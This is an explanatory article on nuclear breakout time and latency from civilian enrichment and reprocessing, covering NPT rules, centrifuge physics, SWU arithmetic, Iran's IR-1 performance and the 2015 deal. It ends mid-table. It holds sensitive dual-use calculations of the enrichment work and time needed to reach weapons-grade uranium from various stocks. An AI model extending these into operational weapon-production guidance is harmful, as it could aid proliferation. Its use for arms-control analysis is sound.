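# Breakout time and nuclear latency from civilian enrichment and reprocessing plants

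## Reactor fuel, bomb material and the plants that make both

Every nuclear weapon contains fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium whose atoms split easily enough to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Civilian reactors run on the same two elements, and two kinds of civilian plant can also produce bomb material. Enrichment plants concentrate the fissile part of natural uranium, and reprocessing plants recover plutonium from used reactor fuel. Owning either kind of plant brings a country closer to a weapon, even if its government has never considered building one. Arms-control analysts usually measure this closeness by breakout time, the time the country would need to produce enough material for one bomb.

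They focus on material because producing it is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp in Physics Today (2008).

### Uranium and enrichment

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element that differ in weight. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent. Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU); from 20 percent upward it is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and at about 90 percent analysts call it weapons-grade. The *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, uses the same 20 percent threshold and classifies HEU as material for direct use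 in a weapon and LEU as material for indirect use.

The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their small difference in weight. Most plants now do this with gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin a uranium gas at very high speed. Each centrifuge produces one stream only slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer, so operators connect many into a cascade, which enriches the gas in steps and leaves behind depleted uranium, called tails. They measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU) and state a plant's capacity in SWU per year.

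The same machines and gas used to make reactor fuel can produce weapons-grade uranium if the operator carries the enrichment further. Wood, Glaser and Kemp calculate that a centrifuge plant large enough to fuel a single commercial reactor could instead make HEU for dozens of weapons a year. They add that the plant could begin switching from LEU to HEU within days, because a centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas and a cascade needs few stages.

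### Plutonium and reprocessing

Plutonium is very rare in nature, but every reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel makes it. A uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. Some of this plutonium splits and adds to the reactor's power, and some remains in the used fuel. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist whose essays Zarate and Sokolski (2009) collected in *Nuclear Heuristics*, put the plutonium content of used power-reactor fuel at about 0.7 percent.

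Plutonium in used fuel is hard to extract because the fuel is intensely radioactive. Obtaining kilograms of plutonium requires handling tonnes of fuel by remote control behind heavy shielding. A reprocessing plant does this, dissolving the fuel and chemically separating out the plutonium and leftover uranium. Once separated, the plutonium is no longer protected by the fuel's radiation. Operators can blend it with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel and put it back into a reactor.

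The civilian case for reprocessing began with a fear of uranium shortage. Wohlstetter recounts that known reserves in the late 1940s came to only 2,000 short tons, and converting the abundant uranium-238 into plutonium seemed the way to make them last. For decades afterwards, parts of the nuclear industry maintained that plutonium from power reactors was unsuitable for bombs. Fuel that stays in a reactor for a long time accumulates heavier plutonium isotopes, which weapon designers would rather avoid. The United States government has since acknowledged that such plutonium can be used in an explosive, and the IAEA applies the same accounting threshold to all plutonium except material that is at least 80 percent plutonium-238, a rare isotope.

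### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, under which the IAEA accounts for and inspects nuclear material in civilian use. In exchange they expected help with civilian nuclear technology and, eventually, disarmament by the five. Article IV calls the peaceful use of nuclear energy an "inalienable right", which must be exercised in line with the promises in Articles I and II not to spread or acquire weapons.

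The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, so each government decides whether to build the plants. Under Article III, members may export equipment for producing fissile material to states without nuclear weapons only if the resulting material comes under safeguards. Supplier governments keep a common list of such equipment, which includes reprocessing plants.

In a non-weapon state with a standard comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA tries to detect three things: diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. A government that declares its enrichment plant and keeps honest accounts can expand its capability for years without doing any of these. Safeguards coverage is very wide. The 190 states in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across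 190 states in 2024* include the five weapon states, which volunteer selected facilities, and India, Israel and Pakistan, where safeguards cover only specified items.

Lawyers and strategists have long disputed whether Article IV reaches this far. In 1977 a British public inquiry considered a plan to reprocess foreign fuel at Windscale. Mr Justice Parker, who led it, read the treaty as a bargain in which the weapon states owed the others every assistance with nuclear energy. Albert Wohlstetter, Gregory Jones and Roberta Wohlstetter rejected that reading in a 1979 paper, also in *Nuclear Heuristics*. Article I bars the weapon states from helping others "in any way" to manufacture nuclear explosives, and they argued that giving a government material that is days or hours away from a bomb would be such help. They also appealed to the treaty's history. It began as an Irish proposal for mutual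 restraint, in which a country gave up the bomb chiefly in return for its neighbours' promise to do the same, and Article IV came later, in the negotiations.

Their argument is strong against exports by the weapon states, to which Article I applies. It is weaker against a plant that a non-weapon state builds for itself, because it requires showing that enriching uranium under inspection already amounts to manufacturing a weapon. Governments have mostly acted as if it does not. Sokolski, in a commentary in the same volume, complained that official American policy still conceded that every state had a right to make its own nuclear fuel.

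### Breakout, weaponisation, latency and hedging

Public debate tends to confuse several measures of how close a country is to a bomb. Breakout time is the time a country needs to produce enough HEU or plutonium for one weapon, and it may still have no weapon at the end of it. Weaponisation is the work of turning that material into a usable weapon. For a country that starts from enriched uranium gas, *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport and Masterson, Arms Control Association, 2020) lists the main tasks as turning the gas into metal, shaping a core, assembling it with the other components and fitting the weapon to a missile or other delivery system. A government can do some of this work in advance, so the time from a decision to a finished bomb can be shorter than breakout time plus the whole of weaponisation.

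A country with 8 kg of separated plutonium in a civilian store has a breakout time of zero, because it already has enough for a bomb. Japan has held many times that amount for decades but has not built a bomb.

Nuclear latency is the ability of a country without nuclear weapons to build them, based on its plants, materials and skills. A country may acquire this ability simply as a by-product of generating electricity. Hedging means keeping it on purpose, as an option to build weapons later. A country that is hedging may have the same plants, under the same inspections, as a latent country that is not. Telling them apart requires evidence of their leaders' intentions, which uranium measurements cannot provide.

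A country can have a short breakout time without having decided to build a weapon. Iran's estimated breakout time was about 12 months under the JCPOA, the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. By June 2020, after Iran had breached several of the deal's limits, the Arms Control Association estimated it at three to six months. But the State Department assessed that same year that Iran had not decided to build a weapon.

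Published breakout times are also limited to plants that outsiders know about, and centrifuge plants are easy to hide. Wood, Glaser and Kemp put a typical centrifuge plant's power use at about 160 watts per square metre, roughly that of a food-service building, compared with 10,000 for the older gaseous-diffusion plants, so heat-sensing cameras cannot pick it out. A government with a secret plant could be much closer to a bomb than anyone would calculate from its declared machines.

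### How much material makes a bomb's worth

To calculate breakout time, analysts usually define "enough material" using the IAEA's significant quantity, the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for HEU. At 90 percent enrichment, about 28 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235 (25 divided by 0.9). For LEU and natural uranium, which need further enrichment, the threshold is 75 kg of uranium-235.

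Some secondary accounts, including the Arms Control Association's, give 4 kg as the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. The IAEA's figure is 8 kg, so an analyst who used the smaller number would estimate that the same stockpile could make twice as many bombs.

The significant quantity includes an allowance for material lost in processing, and it is not a critical mass. Experienced weapon states have built warheads with less, but writers often describe it as the minimum a bomb could contain. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* sets out to correct this error. The figure suits a country making its first device, though such a country may want more than one bomb. Davenport and Masterson think it unlikely that Iran would accept the risks of breaking out for a single untested weapon. Making several would require more material and so take longer.

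The IAEA also estimates conversion times, the time a state would need to turn different kinds of material into finished metal weapon components. Inspectors use these estimates to judge how quickly they must be able to detect a diversion.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium or HEU in unirradiated compounds, including MOX | 1 to 3 weeks |
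| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

For these times, the IAEA assumes that the necessary facilities exist, that the state has tested its processes and that the non-nuclear parts of the weapon are ready. It leaves out the time needed for transport and final assembly. A country that had done none of this preparation would take longer, so the table is not a general estimate of how long weaponisation takes. It does rank materials by how much warning they allow, and separated plutonium allows far less than reactor-grade uranium.

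### Warning time, from 1946 to the 1970s

Concern with warning time is almost as old as the bomb. In January 1946 the United States government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee's consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They started from the observation that peaceful and military development were for much of their course "interchangeable and interdependent". A pledge not to build bombs would therefore rest on good faith, and they did not believe inspections could make it reliable. They cited an estimate that guarding against diversion at one enrichment plant of the period would take 300 inspectors,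 and they expected the constant questioning of each nation's honesty to badly damage relations.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own every uranium mine, enrichment plant, plutonium-producing reactor and plutonium separation plant. If no nation could lawfully operate such a plant, the existence of a national one would itself be a danger signal, and nobody would have to prove what its owner intended. The signal also had to come early enough for other countries to act.

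*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that a nation that seized the authority's plants on its own soil would need "a year or more" to produce enough weapons to influence the outcome of a war. This period covers more than breakout in the modern sense because it includes making finished weapons, and enough of them to be militarily useful. The estimate also depended on the authority keeping its stocks small and, where possible, "denatured", or mixed with isotopes that make them unsuitable for explosives.

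In April 1946, less than two weeks after publishing the report, the Department of State released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, again including Oppenheimer, that tempered hopes for denaturing. They wrote that building and using a plant to reverse the process would probably take one to three years, but that it would be unwise to count on a delay of even one year unless one could be reasonably sure that no such plant already existed. They still expected denaturing to help within the proposed system.

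The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal based on the report, and governments settled for national plants under international inspection, an arrangement the consultants had judged unworkable. In "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" (1976), Wohlstetter warned that under this arrangement many countries could soon "come within hours of a bomb without plainly violating their agreement".

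He argued that fissile material is the main obstacle to a bomb, and that nuclear cooperation agreements did not stop a government from studying weapon design while its civilian programme accumulated the material. Inspectors look for diversion, but a lawful stockpile of separated plutonium involves none. Useful warning begins only when the military purpose becomes unmistakable, and by then almost nothing remains to be done. A government could even build up its stocks in good faith and, in his words, "make up its mind later".

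Industry representatives answered that a country determined to have nuclear weapons would do better to build a dedicated reactor, which would give it purer plutonium at lower cost. Wohlstetter thought they were comparing the wrong costs. A country that has already paid for a power reactor and a reprocessing plant spends little more to get plutonium from them, while an openly military project would expose it to sanctions and lost trade from the start.

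"Hours" was the extreme case, for a government that had finished every other component and had its plutonium or HEU in nearly final form. Even on such assumptions, the IAEA's conversion times run from one to three weeks, and Wohlstetter elsewhere wrote of weeks or days. The argument still holds, because a few weeks is very little time to confirm a violation, agree on a response and carry it out. His projections of how many countries would reach this position were explicitly conditional on their building what they then planned, and by 1976 the separation plants planned in South Korea and Taiwan had already met setbacks.

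The event that marks the start of a breakout changed between 1946 and 1976. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, a breakout would have begun when a national plant appeared or a country seized an international one. Under the NPT, a country may own and run such a plant for decades, and a breakout begins only when it misuses the plant or the material, or expels the inspectors. The physical steps to a bomb are the same, but other countries learn of the danger much later under the NPT.

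Analysts use several kinds of evidence to judge how much time remains in a particular case. They calculate a plant's potential output and model how a government might use it. Inspectors measure the uranium and plutonium on site, and intelligence agencies estimate progress on the weapon itself. Past weapons programmes show how long the work took in some cases, and official documents provide evidence about motive. Statistical studies compare outcomes for countries with and without the capability.

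## What calculation shows about a centrifuge plant

An outsider who knows an enrichment plant's capacity and its operator's uranium stock can calculate how quickly the plant could produce bomb material. The method dates from the Second World War and takes a few lines of arithmetic. The result is a minimum time, because it assumes that every machine works at its stated rate from the first day.

### How centrifuges separate isotopes

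Operators feed uranium hexafluoride, a compound that vaporises at fairly low temperatures, into a centrifuge. The spin pushes the gas towards the wall, but molecules containing uranium-238 are about 1 percent heavier than those containing uranium-235 and crowd closer to it, so the gas near the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. The gas also circulates more slowly along the length of the cylinder. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, explain that this flow carries the lighter isotope to one end and the heavier to the other, which separates them much further than the spin alone would. The operator draws off enriched gas at one end and depleted gas at the other.

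The small gain from one machine is measured by its separation factor, which is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream divided by the same ratio in the depleted stream. For centrifuges it is typically between 1.2 and 1.5. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 for every 140 of uranium-238, while uranium enriched to 90 percent has nine for every one. Enriching natural uranium to 90 percent therefore multiplies the ratio by about 1,260, which takes 39 steps at 1.2 per step. Wood and colleagues put the actual number at 30 to 40 stages for a first-generation machine.

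A single machine also passes very little gas, so each stage of a cascade consists of many centrifuges running side by side. The depleted gas from each stage returns to the previous stage so the plant can recover more of its uranium-235.

### Separative work

Uranium neither appears nor disappears inside the plant. The mass going in must equal the mass coming out, and the same holds for uranium-235 taken by itself:

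F = P + T

F·f = P·p + T·t

F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails. The small letters f, p and t are the shares of uranium-235 in each, written as fractions. Combining the two balances gives the amount of feed needed for each kilogram of product:

F/P = (p − t) / (f − t)

The balances account for the uranium but not for the effort of sorting it. For that, analysts use a value function, in which x is the share of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm:

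V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as either one comes to dominate. The separative work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what entered:

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

With the masses in kilograms, the answer comes out in separative work units.

*SWU for U and Me* (Bernstein 2009) traces this formula to an unpublished 1941 paper by Paul Dirac and a 1942 paper by Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls, who both worked on the British wartime bomb project. Fuchs and Peierls started from entropy, which measures how thoroughly two gases are mixed. If a machine splits some gas into equal halves and shifts the share of uranium-235, x, up by a small amount d in one half and down by d in the other, the entropy falls by an amount proportional to d² / (x(1 − x)). They reasoned that work done on pairs of like molecules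 is wasted, so they divided by x(1 − x) again, which is proportional to the share of pairs that are unlike. V is the function whose second derivative is the resulting factor, 1 / (x(1 − x))².

Bernstein was not persuaded by the second division, since a centrifuge acts on single molecules and not on pairs. But the choice has a practical justification, because it makes the value gained per kilogram of feed independent of the concentration x. A centrifuge has little to sort when nearly all the molecules are alike, and the shift in concentration it can produce is d = k·x(1 − x), where k is a small constant that depends on the machine. The value gained per kilogram of feed is half of d² times the second derivative of V, which equals k²/2.

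A centrifuge does about the same number of separative work units (SWU) in a year whether its operator feeds it natural uranium or uranium already enriched to 60 percent. A single number can therefore describe a plant's capacity, whether the plant is making reactor fuel or bomb material.

A SWU measures separation, not energy, although people often treat it as a unit of energy. The value function corresponds to the minimum work that thermodynamics allows, and Bernstein points out that a real machine needs far more because of friction and lost heat. How much more depends on the technology. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, older gaseous-diffusion plants used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, and modern centrifuge plants use about 50.

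### The work in one bomb's worth

In this example, the feed is natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, and the tails are 0.3 percent. The value function V is 4.869 for the feed and 5.771 for the tails.

This example uses reactor fuel enriched to 3.67 percent, the highest level that the JCPOA allowed Iran. Each kilogram of product requires 8.2 kg of feed and leaves 7.2 kg of tails. V(0.0367) is 3.028, so the separative work per kilogram is 3.028 + 7.2 × 5.771 − 8.2 × 4.869, or about 4.7 SWU.

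Each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 90 percent, requires 218 kg of feed and leaves 217 kg of tails. V(0.9) is 1.758, and the same calculation gives about 193 SWU per kilogram. A significant quantity is 27.8 kg of this uranium, which requires about 5,400 SWU and six tonnes of natural uranium.

A large power reactor needs far more enrichment work than that every year. The Wisconsin Project, an American non-proliferation research group, estimated in late 2015 that Iran's reactor at Bushehr uses about 21 tonnes of fuel a year, which at 4.7 SWU per kilogram is close to 100,000 SWU. A plant with that annual capacity could do a bomb's worth of work in 20 days. The World Nuclear Association gives a higher figure for a typical large reactor, about 140,000 SWU a year, because operators now use more highly enriched fuel. A plant built to supply such a reactor would need two weeks.

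Over a full year, the 100,000-SWU plant could produce about 19 significant quantities. The Wisconsin Project calculated that the same capacity could produce enough uranium for 25 bombs. It assumed that a finished bomb contains 16 kg of weapons-grade uranium and that 20 percent is lost in processing, so each bomb requires 20 kg of enriched uranium. Producing that takes about 4,000 SWU, less than a significant quantity requires. Both figures are valid, but they use different definitions of a bomb's worth, which is the first thing to check when comparing published breakout times.

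The amount of uranium-235 the operator chooses to leave in the tails matters almost as much. *Another Dirac* (2010) notes that leaving more can help when uranium hexafluoride is plentiful. Raising the tails from 0.2 to 0.4 percent cuts the work needed for a significant quantity from about 6,300 SWU to about 4,700, but raises the natural uranium needed from under five tonnes to eight. Commercial operators choose a level by comparing the prices of uranium and enrichment, while a government in a hurry would presumably use more uranium to save time.

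Counting centrifuges without knowing their type gives almost no idea of capacity. The physicist John Holdren writes in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that a modern Western machine does about 50 SWU a year, so the 100,000-SWU plant would need 2,000 of them. The Wisconsin Project calculated that Iran would need 126,500 of its first-generation IR-1 machines to do the same work.

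The calculation stops being informative for the largest plants. Japan plans to have 1.5 million SWU a year at Rokkasho, where the World Nuclear Association reports long delays. According to the formula, a plant of that size could do the enrichment work for one bomb in just over a day. The actual time would depend on how long the operator took to prepare the cascades and start withdrawing the product, which the formula omits.

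### Enriched uranium as stored work

Most of the separative work in producing weapons-grade uranium is done at low enrichment levels, because that is where the plant removes most of the uranium-238. Natural uranium contains 140 kg of uranium-238 for each kilogram of uranium-235. That falls to 26 kg at 3.67 percent enrichment, 4 kg at 20 percent, and about 0.7 kg at 60 percent. By the time a plant has made ordinary reactor fuel, it has removed about four-fifths of the uranium-238 and has a much smaller mass of gas left to process.

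Some of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium has therefore already been done in a stock of enriched uranium. The table shows how much work remains to produce one significant quantity at 90 percent enrichment, and how long that would take in each of two plants. The smaller plant has a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year, roughly that of Iran's main plant at Natanz in 2011.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Share of work already done | Time at 100,000 SWU a year | Time at 5,000 SWU a year |
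|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | none | 20 days | 13 months |
| 3.67 percent | 840 kg | 1,460 SWU | 73 percent | 5 days | 3.5 months |
| 20 percent | 129 kg | 430 SWU | 92 percent | 38 hours | 1 month |
| 60 percent | 42 kg | 114 SWU | 98 percent | 10 hours | 8 days |

The shares depend on how much uranium-235 is assumed to remain in the leftovers. Making the 3.67 percent uranium leaves tails at 0.3 percent, as before. When the operator enriches it further, these figures assume that the leftovers come out at 0.711 percent, the natural level, and return to the store of natural uranium. If the operator instead strips the leftovers down to 0.3 percent every time, the share of the work already done at 3.67 percent falls from 73 to 64 percent. The plant then uses 27 kg of reactor-grade uranium per kilogram of product instead of 30, but enriching it further takes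 about a third more work.

This explains why published shares differ. Holdren keeps the tails at 0.3 percent throughout, aims for 93 percent, and finds that 71 percent of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 5 percent enrichment. If the tails were instead at the natural level and the product at 90 percent, that share would be 78 percent. At 60 percent enrichment these assumptions make little difference, and Holdren's figure is 97 percent. The Wisconsin Project assumes tails of 1 percent, which is richer than natural uranium. This is sensible for a government with plenty of LEU and very little time, though it would be absurd in a commercial plant.

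Uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, the line between LEU and HEU, still counts as LEU even though more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade is already done. Almost no power reactors have needed such fuel until now, but the World Nuclear Association reports growing interest in fuel enriched to between 5 and 20 percent for new reactor designs. A country that builds these reactors would have a civilian reason to hold that fuel.

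Wood and colleagues estimate that a country could break out about three times faster with LEU than with natural uranium. They suggest requiring operators to keep enriched uranium away from the plant and store it as an oxide, which the country would have to convert back into hexafluoride before enriching it further. Removing all the 3.67 percent uranium would extend the breakout time for the 5,000-SWU plant from three and a half months to more than a year, but would add only 15 days for the 100,000-SWU plant. They accept that the measure works only for small plants, since a country with a large one can break out quickly from natural uranium.

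### Turning a fuel plant to weapons-grade uranium

The formula assumes that the operator can apply the plant's separative work to any uranium at any time. A real cascade has a fixed number of stages and fixed pipework, both designed for one product, so an operator who feeds natural uranium into a cascade built for reactor fuel gets reactor fuel. Finding out how much this slows a breakout requires simulating the plant.

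In *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, Glaser (2008) used an analytical model, first developed in the 1980s, to work out the main characteristics of several hypothetical centrifuge designs. Glaser then ran breakout scenarios for a typical first-generation machine, starting from either natural or already enriched uranium. Wood and colleagues summarise results for two plants of Pakistani P-1 centrifuges, the type from which Iran derived the IR-1. One plant has 1,968 machines and the other 5,904.

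The operator has two broad options. In batch recycling, the operator leaves the cascades as they are, collects their product and feeds it through them again until it reaches weapons grade. Production can begin within days, but the cascades are the wrong shape for making HEU and waste some of their capacity. The operator can instead reconnect the cascades into a longer and narrower arrangement suited to HEU. This uses the machines more efficiently once it is running, but replacing the complex pipework could take several weeks or months. *Editor's Note* (2008), which introduces Glaser's article in *Science & Global Security*, distinguishes two ways of reconnecting cascades, joining existing ones together and repiping them completely.

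The simulations give production in kilograms of HEU per year. Dividing by 27.8 kg turns this into the time for one significant quantity.

| Plant and feed | HEU per year | Time for one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 5,904 machines, natural uranium, batch recycling | about 40 kg | 8 months |
| 5,904 machines, natural uranium, cascades reconnected | more than 90 kg | under 4 months, plus the time for new pipework |
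| 1,968 machines, LEU at 3.5 percent | 90 kg | under 4 months |
| 5,904 machines, LEU at 3.5 percent | about 270 kg | 5 to 6 weeks |

A plant fed with low-enriched uranium (LEU) does as well as one three times its size that starts from natural uranium after weeks of piping changes. Wood and colleagues therefore consider the natural-uranium route less credible. A government could do most of the enrichment openly, under safeguards, by making reactor fuel, and break out only once it had a stock of LEU.

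Glaser credited the first-generation machine with 2.5 SWU a year, which gives the smaller plant a capacity of 4,920 SWU a year. Producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes 54 SWU if the feed is enriched to 3.5 percent and the leftovers are at the natural level. The simple formula therefore gives 91 kg a year, close to the simulation's 90 kg.

The agreement is worse for natural uranium. By the formula, the larger plant's 14,760 SWU is enough for 76 kg a year with tails at 0.3 percent, but batch recycling produced about half of that. With the cascades reconnected, the simulated plant produced more than 76 kg, so its tails must have contained more than 0.3 percent uranium-235. An analyst who uses the formula alone will therefore get a fair estimate for a country with a stock of LEU, but may greatly underestimate the time for one that starts from natural uranium and does not reconnect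 its cascades.

A plant can also sustain the rates in the table only while its LEU feed lasts. Producing 270 kg of HEU would use more than eight tonnes of LEU. A country with one tonne of LEU could still make one significant quantity in five or six weeks, but would then have to start from natural uranium to make the next.

Changing the product of a gaseous-diffusion plant took much longer. Those plants pushed uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. Wood and colleagues give a separation factor of at most 1.004 per stage, so multiplying the ratio of the isotopes by 1,260 takes nearly 1,800 stages even if each achieves its full effect. The World Nuclear Association says that reactor fuel alone required some 1,400 stages, compared with 10 to 20 for centrifuges. Each diffusion stage also held a large volume of gas, and after any change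 the new concentrations had to spread through all of it before the plant could deliver the new product.

A centrifuge can hold only a few grams of gas, because at higher pressure the uranium hexafluoride would condense on the wall and unbalance the rotor. An operator can flush a stage in less than an hour, so the whole cascade settles quickly after a change. *Editor's Note* concludes from Glaser's work that centrifuges offer a much faster route to weapons material than diffusion in every scenario examined. The last diffusion plants have closed, so this now applies to the whole enrichment industry.

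### Output on paper and output at Natanz

All the times calculated so far depend on how many SWU one machine produces in a year, and for Iran's IR-1 the experts got this badly wrong for years. In *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), the analyst Joshua Pollack collected 33 published estimates from March 2003 to February 2010. The earliest, from officials just as inspectors were first seeing the machines, put the output at 7 to 15 SWU a year. Later in 2003, estimates fell to about 2. By the end of 2009, analysts working from IAEA reports put it below 1.

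Pollack noticed that the estimates fell in bursts, each after new information came out: the discovery of what the centrifuge's design was derived from, a television interview in which the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation gave production figures, and then the IAEA's regular reports on Natanz. Often a newcomer to the debate made the first lower estimate, and the established experts followed.

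Part of the disagreement came from confusing a centrifuge's nominal output, which is the most its design could achieve, with its actual output, averaged over thousands of centrifuges in a working plant. Physicists can model the nominal output, but breakout time depends on the actual output. Dirac derived a theoretical ceiling that depends on a centrifuge's length and speed, and real designs fall short of it because of the way the gas flows inside them. Glaser's 2.5 SWU was a nominal figure, as was the 2.1 to 2.2 that Houston Wood calculated for the P-1 with computer codes from the American centrifuge programme. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington research group, insisted on 3 because it believed that the IR-1 descended from a different European machine.

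By February 2010 five sets of experts had published overlapping ranges for the actual output of an Iranian centrifuge, most of them between 0.5 and 1 SWU a year. Pollack declared a truce in Arms Control Wonk's *Consensus Emerges on Iran's Centrifuges* (2010), but noted that none of the experts had given a confidence level for their range.

Albright and Walrond (2011) used the IAEA's production data to calculate the average output per machine over successive periods in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*. The average was below 0.5 SWU at times in 2008 and 2009. From late 2009 onwards it stayed between about 0.75 and 1, coming close to 1 in 2010 and falling to 0.74 by August 2011. The Wisconsin Project used 0.79 in 2015. Iran's machines produced about a third of what Glaser had modelled.

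Changing only the assumed output per machine has a large effect on breakout time. The plant with 5,904 machines and a stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent needs about 1,500 SWU to produce a significant quantity. At 15 SWU per machine a year, the top of the 2003 range, this takes six days. At Glaser's 2.5 it takes 37 days, and at 0.8 it takes nearly four months.

Breakage explains some of the shortfall. The IR-1 descends from a Dutch design that also broke down often. Albright and Walrond found that in the year to August 2011 Iran needed 5,860 centrifuges to produce about 150 kg of LEU a month, while a year earlier 4,820 would have been enough. The plant also used about 13 kg of natural uranium hexafluoride for each kilogram of product, although Iran's description of the cascades implied 10. Albright and Walrond suspected that much of the excess had gone into dump tanks, and estimated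 that about a tenth of the plant's total separative work ended up there. Operators empty a cascade into these tanks when centrifuges vibrate or fail, so that the mixed gas does not dilute the product.

They could not tell which cause mattered most. Many of the machines were nearly five years old, which is a long life for an early design. Iran might not have mastered the very precise manufacturing that centrifuges require. The Stuxnet malware had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz by changing their speed, and it might have shortened the lives of others. A model of a single, properly working centrifuge could not have shown any of these effects.

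The Wisconsin Project notes that startup also takes time, because new cascades must run for a while before the operator can withdraw any product. This delay does not affect a plant that has been making LEU for years, but it would matter if a government planned to install more machines during the breakout or to reconnect its cascades.

The observed average can also be wrong in the other direction. Analysts divide the plant's production by the number of centrifuges that inspectors saw running, but inspectors were not always there. If more machines ran between visits, each one did less work than the average suggests. Some of the machines counted as running may not have been enriching, in which case the rest did more. The Wisconsin Project adds that Iran could have chosen to run its centrifuges below full capacity. A government that did this could raise its output when it broke out, so a breakout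 time based on its past production would be too long.

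## Modelled estimates of the one-year breakout time in the 2015 Iran deal

Between 2013 and 2015, Iran and six powers negotiated limits on Iran's enrichment plants. American negotiators judged proposals by the breakout time they would leave, and wanted at least a year. The resulting agreement, the JCPOA of July 2015, set some of the inputs to the calculation, including the number of working centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium. Analysts had to make assumptions about inputs the deal could not set, namely how well the centrifuges would perform, how quickly Iran could bring stored ones back into use and how much uranium it would put in a bomb. Published estimates of breakout time under the deal ranged from about three to fourteen months, largely because these assumptions differed.

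### Why negotiators chose breakout time

For a decade the United States had opposed any enrichment in Iran, and Iran had refused to give it up. In about that time, Iran went from 164 centrifuges to 19,000, according to *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* (Beasley and Mehvar, 2024). President Obama's administration then stopped trying to prevent all enrichment and instead tried to keep Iran a known number of months away from a bomb.

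Iran's breakout time was very short before the 2015 deal. *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (Samore 2015), a guide by a team at Harvard's Belfer Center, gives one to two months in November 2013, just before an interim deal, and two to three months under that deal. Other accounts give two to three months for both periods. In late 2013 Iran held 196 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to nearly 20 percent, about enough for one bomb after further enrichment. By 2015 none of its uranium at that level remained as gas.

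American officials believed that a year would give them time to detect a violation and respond with diplomacy or force. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, and Simon Henderson explain this reasoning in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* (2015). They expected that confirming a violation alone would take several months, because inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to agree on the facts, persuade their political leaders and then persuade other governments.

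Iran at first resisted the breakout-time measure, but by the end of 2014 it had accepted that the United States would not agree to less than a year. The United States kept its calculations classified and Iran made its own, so the two sides had trouble comparing proposals. According to Beasley and Mehvar, the talks progressed once two scientists, US energy secretary Ernest Moniz and Iranian atomic energy chief Ali Akbar Salehi, took over the technical questions in February 2015.

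The figure also had a political purpose. Gary Gambill, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in February 2015, quoted Samore, Obama's former arms-control coordinator, as saying that the administration needed a year "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies". Gambill doubted that the extra months would help much, because bombing the plants would take a few weeks at most and a government already racing for a bomb was unlikely to negotiate. Albright, the president of the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), had argued that with a short breakout time, force would be the only possible response. Gambill thought that the threat of force might deter Iran better than a long period of bargaining would.

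An early American proposal would have left Iran 1,500 IR-1 centrifuges. At one SWU a year each, they would have needed nearly a year to turn reactor-grade uranium into a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium, so Iran could have kept its whole stock of low-enriched uranium. But Iran insisted on running several thousand centrifuges. For the breakout time to reach a year with that many, Iran had to give up nearly all the uranium it had already enriched.

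### What the deal limited

The deal lowered the plant's capacity and the amount of enrichment work already stored in enriched uranium. The figures for mid-2015 come from Samore and from the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*.

| | Mid-2015 | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
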